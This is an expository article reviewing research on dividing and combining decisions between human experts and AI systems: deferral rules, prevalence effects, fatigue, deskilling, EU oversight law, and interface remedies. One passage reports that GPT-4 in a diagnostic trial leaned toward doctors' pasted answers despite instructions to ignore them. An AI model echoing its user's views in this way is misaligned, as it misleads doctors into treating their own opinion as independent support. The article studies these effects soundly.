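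*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) merges a person's answer with a model's probabilities without using the person's confidence. For each possible answer, the formula multiplies the model's probability by how often the person says what she said when that answer is true, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose a doctor calls 90% of ill patients ill, but also 60% of healthy ones. The model puts a patient's chance of illness at 40%, and she says "ill". The products are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for illness and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for health, so the merged probability of illness is 50%. If she says "healthy", the products are 0.04 and 0.24, and the probability falls to 14%. Her "healthy" changes the probability more than her "ill" because it goes against her bias. On two standard image datasets, the merged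 answers consistently beat both the person and the model, and the formula needed as few as ten labelled examples.

Multiplying in this way assumes the two judgements are independent once the true answer is known, so such a formula can count shared evidence twice, as a radiologist does. Learning the weights from joint records avoids this, as logistic regression did in the chest X-ray study.

Merging saves no expert time, and the gain in accuracy may be too small to justify that. In the clinic, assume that ill and healthy patients are equally common and that each party errs equally often on both. If neither party reports its confidence, the best formula follows the doctor on typical cases and the AI on the others. It gets the same 912 right as the division did, with 200 more readings. In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the statements was about as accurate as the best formula the economists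 could fit to both judgements. Merging has more to offer when avoiding errors matters more than saving expert time, and when the expert knows things that can't be inferred from the AI's confidence or the type of case.

### When the expert should defer

Often no rule determines which cases go to the AI, so the expert has to decide for herself. She should leave a decision to the AI when it is more likely to be right than she is, so she needs a good estimate of her own accuracy on that case.

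Suppose the first doctor knows that the AI is right on 88% of cases. If she believes she is right on 92% of every kind of case, she never defers to it and gets 836 right. If she underrates herself and puts her accuracy at 80% on every kind, she always defers and gets 880 right. She gets 912 right only if she knows that she is right on 92% of the typical cases and half of the others, and so defers only on the others. This may be hard for someone who judges by resemblance, because she will feel sure about a healthy patient who looks just like a textbook case of heart disease.

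The fact-checking experiment suggests that overconfidence is the main obstacle, at least for lay people. Participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Radiologists, however, appeared to give the AI too little weight. If overconfidence is the problem, showing experts how accurate the AI is will do little for those who have never seen how accurate they are themselves.

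Records of disagreements with the AI can help even a well-calibrated expert, because she may be much less accurate when the AI contradicts her than she is overall. The knee MRI readers were right 76% of the time on their own and 46% when they overruled the AI.

### Where a person has to decide

Some of these divisions may be illegal. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Having a person sign off on a decision doesn't necessarily exempt it from the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

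The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that assess loan applicants, asylum seekers or defendants, and many medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, but it has no matching requirement for automation neglect, although experts in most of the recent trials lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case, so a system that decides the clear ones alone could comply if someone can monitor it and step in.

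Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty was due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and asylum, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A bank or hospital should check the current text before relying on these dates.

Where a person must make every decision, the designer can still choose what that person sees. In the fact-checking experiment, the best such design always showed the AI's probability, and hiding it was significantly worse. A simpler signal with three levels, like a traffic light, did about as well as the full probability. With the chest X-rays, however, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate on uncertain cases, so a hospital with similar radiologists would do better to show it only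 when the AI is confident that a finding is absent.

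## How sharing cases with an AI changes the expert

A rule for dividing cases between an expert and an AI usually relies on records of the expert's accuracy from when she saw every patient. Once the AI takes some of the patients, she sees a different mix, and her fatigue and skill may change too.

### Rare illnesses

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

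In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, when half the scans showed cancer.

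| Setting | Share of scans with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before saying yes when yes is rarely the answer. This is correct under Bayes' rule. Suppose a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, so a radiologist should call a woman back when the odds of cancer are above 1 to 20. If 1% of women have cancer, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the scan has to provide evidence of about five to one in favour of cancer. If half of them have it, the radiologist should call back everyone whose scan is not at least twenty-to-one evidence of health. Even a radiologist who follows the rule perfectly will therefore miss a larger share of cancers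 when cancer is rare. Evans and Wolfe's team think that demanding more evidence for rare things serves people well in most of life but may not suit cancer screening.

A stricter threshold should also reduce false alarms, but in the clinic they fell less than expected. If suspicion follows a bell curve among both healthy and ill women, a threshold change that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20%, though this figure comes from only 50 readings. Some of the extra misses may therefore have another cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people who rarely find anything stop paying attention. The clinic also differed from the laboratory in ways other than the share of cancers.

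Two other findings support the threshold account. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones, and the bursts also caused more false alarms. Feedback seems to make people stricter. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which the effect appeared when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and weakened or disappeared when they did not. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to put more borderline cases in the rare category.

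When an AI clears the obviously healthy scans, cancer becomes more common among the rest. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and the AI correctly clears 700 healthy ones, the share with cancer among the women whose scans the radiologist reads rises from 1% to 3.3%. The radiologist will probably miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms than we would expect from her old records.

### A lopsided pile of cases

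A system that learns to defer can also change the mix of cases experts see in a less helpful way. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of deferral system on four datasets and checked which cases they passed to people. Systems are less confident about classes that were rare in training, so they pass on a larger share of them. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Systems that passed on 10% of all X-rays passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

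If new X-rays had the same 3% share, collapsed lungs would still make up only 12% to 16% of the radiologist's pile. A pile becomes lopsided when the training data are short of a class that is common among the new cases. The researchers created this situation by cutting back one type of galaxy in a set of training photographs. That type rose from about half of the cases passed to the expert to about 90% with two of the systems and 67% with the third. A hospital might get the same result from a system trained in a country where a disease is much rarer.

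To test how an uneven mix of cases affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones, without feedback. Some participants saw an even mix and the others a mix of nine to one. The figures in the table come from the paper, except the two marked "about", which are calculated from the others.

| Galaxies shown | Right on smooth ones | Right on non-smooth ones | Right overall |
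|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% |

Participants did worst on whichever type they saw most. The 90%-smooth group could still tell the types apart nearly as well as the group with the even mix, averaging 74% across the two types against 75%. But their threshold had shifted so that they gave the rare answer too often, the opposite of the prevalence effect. Someone in the 90%-smooth group who always answered "smooth" would have scored 90%, more than the group did.

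Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and distrusted long runs of the same answer, much as students do in multiple-choice exams when the correct answer has been "B" several times in a row. Like the asylum judges' gambler's fallacy, this distrust may come from representativeness. The researchers found that switches from one answer to the other were more often wrong after longer runs of identical answers in the lopsided groups, but not in the even group.

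That analysis was exploratory, and the reversal that Caruso and colleagues describe would produce much the same errors. People who seldom see a non-smooth galaxy and never hear whether they were right may start to count doubtful galaxies as non-smooth, even if they have no beliefs about runs.

The participants were also not professionals. They had seen 12 example galaxies and practised on four. Nobody has run the experiment on radiologists, who have learned over years how often to expect a collapsed lung. A radiologist may find it harder than a beginner to give up that expectation when a system changes her mix of cases, or she may read the images well enough to need it less.

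### Tired experts

Accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. A rule that assigns cases by the radiologist's average accuracy over the morning will send too few cases early on and too many later.

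Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that an expert's accuracy depends on how many cases she has handled since she started. It rises briefly as she warms up and then falls:

accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here m is the number of cases after which the expert's accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how steeply it falls. In one of the paper's example curves, her accuracy has a peak of 100% and a floor of 70%, and k is 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, m is 37.5, so she is right 96% of the time after 20 cases and 73% after 60. An AI that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than she is after about 44 cases.

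In this model, only the cases she handles tire her. Each one makes her somewhat less accurate on later cases, so a system should avoid tiring her with cases the AI would get right. Zhang and colleagues' system learns by trial and error when to call on her, within a fixed limit on the number of human decisions. On four collections of images, including slides of colon tissue, it was more accurate than four existing methods for every share of cases given to the AI. But the researchers simulated the experts with the same formula they had used to train the system, an advantage it would not have with a real pathologist.

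Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of assuming any particular curve. It has that record only for the cases it passed to her. They compared the system with a standard deferral system that ignores time.

| Test | Standard system | System that tracks the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, simulated radiologist (AUC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Everyday images, simulated annotator with the sharpest decline (accuracy) | 90.4% | 93.7% |
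| Everyday images, simulated annotator with the mildest decline (accuracy) | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The X-ray result probably overstates the benefit because the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's weekly pattern of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The results on everyday images are more convincing. When Mou and colleagues replayed three annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

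Most of the gain came from knowing how far into the session the expert was. Hiding her record from the system reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. The record mattered more when her accuracy dropped in a way not included in the training data, but it still added no more than 0.58 points. This is useful to a hospital, which always knows how far into a session an expert is but may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

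In both models, hard and easy cases tire the expert equally. A deferral system tends to keep the easy cases and pass the hard ones to the expert, so a radiologist who works with such a system may tire after fewer cases than the models predict.

### Doctors who get used to the AI

Experts may also lose skills they stop using. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

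Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that began after the AI's introduction would therefore show a gain of 2.9 points from using it, although the doctors had done at least as well on their own a few months earlier.

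Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that a heavier workload might explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

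*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of such a loss, and most later studies of colonoscopy have not found one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI, then with one, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

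| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss. A doctor who had stopped noticing very small growths would also look unchanged on this measure.

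The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. It would still matter to a clinic that keeps its AI and needs doctors to handle some cases without it.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without the AI did not fall after it was introduced. Beginners may even benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with an AI performed better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors.

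Doctors in all of these studies continued to see every kind of patient. A sorting rule can mean they never see one kind, and none of the studies tested how that affects their skill.

### What a deferral rule would have to measure

A small change in the expert can make a rule for sharing cases wrong. In the clinic that gives its typical cases to the doctor, she is only four points more accurate on them than the AI (92% against 88%). If her accuracy on those cases fell by more than that, the clinic would do better giving every case to the AI. The galaxy sorters who saw mostly smooth galaxies were 10 points less accurate on smooth galaxies than those who saw an even mix.

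The clinic therefore has to measure her accuracy while the rule is running, because the rule determines her mix of cases and her workload. If the clinic changes the rule, it has to measure again. It also needs separate figures for ill and healthy patients. On the 100 mammograms that Evans and colleagues used, radiologists were right about 75% of the time in the clinic and 80% in the laboratory, but the share of cancers they missed differed by 18 percentage points. Recording the time and the number of cases she has already read that day would show whether she tires.

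A doctor's skill is harder to track. The clinic would have to give her some cases without the AI's output, including the kinds that the AI now decides, and find out the correct answers. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely slip scans with known answers into the normal workload. Measuring an accuracy of 92% to within four percentage points either way would take about 180 such cases, so most clinics would have to pool results from several doctors and would miss changes in any one doctor's skill.

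A rule for assigning cases can also cut off the evidence needed to correct it. If the system estimates that a doctor has become unreliable and stops sending her cases, it gets no more answers from her and can't detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case anyway.

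## Ways to correct the assisted expert's errors

When an expert makes every decision with an AI's advice, a designer can still change when the advice appears, what comes with it and what the expert learns afterwards. Early tests of such changes, from 2021 to 2023, mostly used lay people and tried to stop them from following wrong advice. In most of the recent trials, doctors lost more by rejecting good advice than by following wrong advice. A change that makes them warier of the AI can therefore do harm even if it works as intended.

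### Committing to an answer first

An expert who anchors on the AI's answer could record her own before seeing it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's probabilities from the start, with a red triangle beside any finding it put at 60% or more. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the same information, and could then revise them.

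Those who committed first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Of the findings the AI flagged as present, they marked 65%, against 71% in the other group. Overall, they were right on 90% of findings and the other group on 91%, while the AI alone was right on 94%. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of one percentage point.

The radiologists who committed to an answer first changed only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Judged by the majority verdict of at least ten other radiologists, the AI was four percentage points more accurate overall. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of them (about 7.5% of all findings, against about 3.5% for the radiologists).

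Radiologists who committed first took about as long on average (191 seconds per image against 189), but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

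In this trial, the order in which the doctor and the AI answered also changed the AI's advice. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the model sometimes leaned towards them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first and 3% of cases where the AI did. A doctor who takes this agreement as independent support counts her own opinion twice. A designer can prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

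Recording provisional answers may still be worthwhile for other reasons. They show how accurate the expert is without help, which a hospital needs to know if it wants to divide cases between her and the AI. In the malpractice experiment, mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less if she had first read the scan alone.

### Prompts that force a pause

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make people stop and think. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes their spread to AI-assisted work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and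 explained them, and it was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, the pauses cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Correct answers in those cases rose from 8% to 27%, though people with no AI were right 49% of the time. Accuracy across all the meals rose only from 56% to 57%. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

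Remedies like this swap one error for another, and whether the swap is worth making depends on how often the AI is wrong:

break-even error rate = loss when the AI is right / (loss when the AI is right + gain when the AI is wrong)

| Remedy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right | Break-even error rate | AI's actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, online workers | 8% → 27% | 72% → 67% | 21% | 25% |
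| Committing first, veterinary radiologists | 62% → 66% | 96% → 94% | 33% | 6% |

The radiologists' accuracy figures cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree, while the 6% covers all findings. If the AI in the meal experiment had been wrong 10% of the time, the same pauses would have lowered accuracy by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 19 = 2.6 points. The thresholds are rough because some of the losses are small differences between uncertain averages, and people might react differently to a better AI.

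Participants rated the designs with pauses as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who picked both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. A 30-second wait per case would also take half an hour a day from a doctor who sees 60 cases.

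### Explanations

An explanation might help an expert catch the AI's mistakes without slowing her down on every case. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested explanations with 1,626 online participants, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people so that teams had a fair chance of beating both. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on book reviews or law-school admission questions either.

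On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people check an explanation if doing so takes much less effort than solving the problem. They asked online participants to find the exit from mazes with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. One kind of explanation highlighted a route, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighted route made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. A route written out as "left, left, up" didn't help, because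 following it took about as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

Errors in medical explanations are seldom obvious. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered first, then rated whether each source the AI system cited supported its answer. These steps made them commit to an answer and pause to check the system's, but they still usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. A source can support a general claim that doesn't apply to the patient, and it is easier to check whether the source supports the claim than whether the claim applies. The experiment had no condition without citations, so it can't show whether citations helped overall.

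Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list, even though listing several diagnoses is a standard way to stop doctors fixing on one. Step-by-step explanations did better, and length doesn't account for the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189.

### Showing how sure the AI is

An expert who knows how confident the AI is can divide the cases herself, as a sorting rule would, by following the AI where it is confident and relying on her own judgement elsewhere. This works only if the AI's confidence is accurate and she uses it well. Showing confidence made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues saw both a probability and a red triangle, and the triangle seems to have had the larger effect. Those who saw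 the AI's output from the start marked findings as present 20% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 55–59%, and 48% of the time when it gave 60–65% and the triangle appeared. A difference of a few points in the probability can't justify such a jump. Showing only the number might remove it, but the study didn't test that.

Confidence figures don't prevent double counting either. The radiologists who read chest X-rays saw the AI's probability and still raised their estimates in response when they should have lowered them. Writing the probability as a count of similar patients helps people use base rates, but it wouldn't correct that mistake.

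*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) tested warnings added to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group of physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings had no effect on the three cases without errors, they raised scores by about 15 points on the other three.

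The gain may not mean the physicians became better at judging advice, since the traffic light gave them new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. Those models may find a planted error easier to spot than a mistake they would make themselves. In a clinic whose AI was wrong in one case in ten, a 15-point gain on those cases would be only 1.5 points overall, before subtracting any harm from red lights on good advice. The 7.6-point figure combines sound and altered cases, so it doesn't show whether the warnings caused such harm.

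### Holding advice back

An interface can also hide the AI's output where it tends to mislead. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the chest X-ray experiment, has proposed such a rule. The AI would read the cases where its confidence was high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its output only when they were unsure.

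The last part relies on clinicians knowing when they might be wrong. The doctor who judges by resemblance gets 100 of the clinic's 200 unusual patients wrong. If she feels unsure about only 40 of those 100, the rule hides the AI's answer on the other 60. An AI that is right on 88% of unusual patients, independently of her errors, would have had the right answer for about 53 of those 60. Hiding advice according to the AI's own confidence avoids this problem, but in the fact-checking experiment, people who had to decide every case did significantly worse when they couldn't see the AI's probability.

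*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested an AI that explained only its own answer when it was confident, but also gave the case for the alternative when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because people who rightly doubt an AI's answer still have to find a better one.

### Advice limited to what the expert lacks

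An expert who trusts the AI exactly as much as it deserves can still count shared evidence twice. If the AI reported only evidence that she didn't already have, she could safely treat its advice as independent. In the model of Amin and colleagues, her expected error would then be

1 / (prior precision + expert's precision + (1 − overlap) × AI's precision)

The table applies this to their doctor with four clues, who has an AI with two.

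| Overlap | Doctor alone | With the AI's full estimate, double counted | With only the new clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.167 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.200 |

Advice of this kind could never make her perform worse than she does alone, as long as she doesn't give it too much weight. If she gives it too little, she loses part of the benefit.

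Enke and Zimmermann in effect tested the idea on students, who hardly double counted information when nothing they saw was repeated. But the experimenters knew what each participant had already seen. A hospital's system has no record of what a radiologist has noticed in a scan, and it is hard to remove the effect of one shadow from an image classifier's probability. A language model could more plausibly list the facts in a patient's file that the doctor's notes leave out, provided it had analysed the case before reading the notes.

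In Everett and colleagues' trial, after the doctor and the model had both answered, the model could produce a table that labelled each diagnosis as the doctor's, the AI's or both, with arguments for and against. The labels show which diagnoses the two share, but not whether they reached them from the same evidence. Both groups that used AI had access to the table, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the AI's advice. The model left the table out in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first.

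### Practice with feedback

Experts who reject good advice have often misjudged how reliable they or the AI are on a particular kind of case. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did little to change this in the age-guessing experiment. Showing them the right answer after each case could let them learn how reliable they and the AI are on each kind.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that researchers have underestimated human-AI teams by giving people no chance to learn. Among the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they found only ten whose experiments told participants the correct answers during the main task. These ten supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. The typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback.

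The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between teams and the better of the human and the AI working alone. A negative number means the team did worse.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Team against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
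| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence that feedback matters in general is weak. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't, and the interval for the difference just includes zero. In experiments where the AI gave explanations, the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results whether to believe them.

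Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish this, because none of the studies compared participants with and without feedback. Experiments with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. At least 36 of the 98 comparisons came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, whose questions were chosen to make people and the AI about equally accurate, which gives a team more room to beat both. Berger and colleagues added other features of the experiments to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effects never changed, but this doesn't rule out several differences acting together. A result from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also counts against their interpretation, since its participants received feedback, yet those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

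The experiments on feedback may have been too short to show its full value. Suppose an expert disagrees with the AI on a fifth of cases and is right in 35% of those disagreements. In 30 cases she meets six disagreements, and the share she gets right has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, so she can't tell whether to defer to the AI. To distinguish 35% from an even chance she needs about 40 disagreements, or 200 cases, and several times as many if the answer differs between kinds of patient. Only three of the ten papers with feedback looked at whether people improved during the experiment. Berger and colleagues reanalysed three sets of case-by-case data and found that people moved towards the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals.

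A hospital could correct an expert's errors faster by giving her the combined results of her decisions. A note that she had overruled the AI 40 times on unusual patients and been right 14 times would be more useful than 40 separate verdicts, because a sensible override sometimes turns out to be wrong and a careless one sometimes turns out to be right. The hospital would need her answer, the AI's answer and the eventual diagnosis for each patient, and some diagnoses arrive months later or never. If a panel settles the diagnosis, it should not see the AI's output, because its verdicts may then drift towards the AI's.

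Research on rare targets suggests that people become more reluctant to report a target when they learn the result of every case. A radiologist given such feedback might therefore reject fewer good AI suggestions but miss more cancers in the scans she judges alone. Feedback also did little to reduce double counting among Enke and Zimmermann's traders.

Teaching doctors about AI errors is easier to arrange than feedback, but seems a poor substitute. All the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without the course. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis without AI in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than lessons about bias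 did.

Experts at work have far more disagreements with an AI than participants in an experiment do. The radiologists with the clot-detecting AI rejected fewer of its findings over time, but nobody had randomised what they learned about their own overrides. A hospital with follow-up scans could send randomly chosen radiologists a monthly record of how their overrides turned out and compare their decisions with those of the others. It could separately count the good advice each group rejected and the bad advice each accepted.
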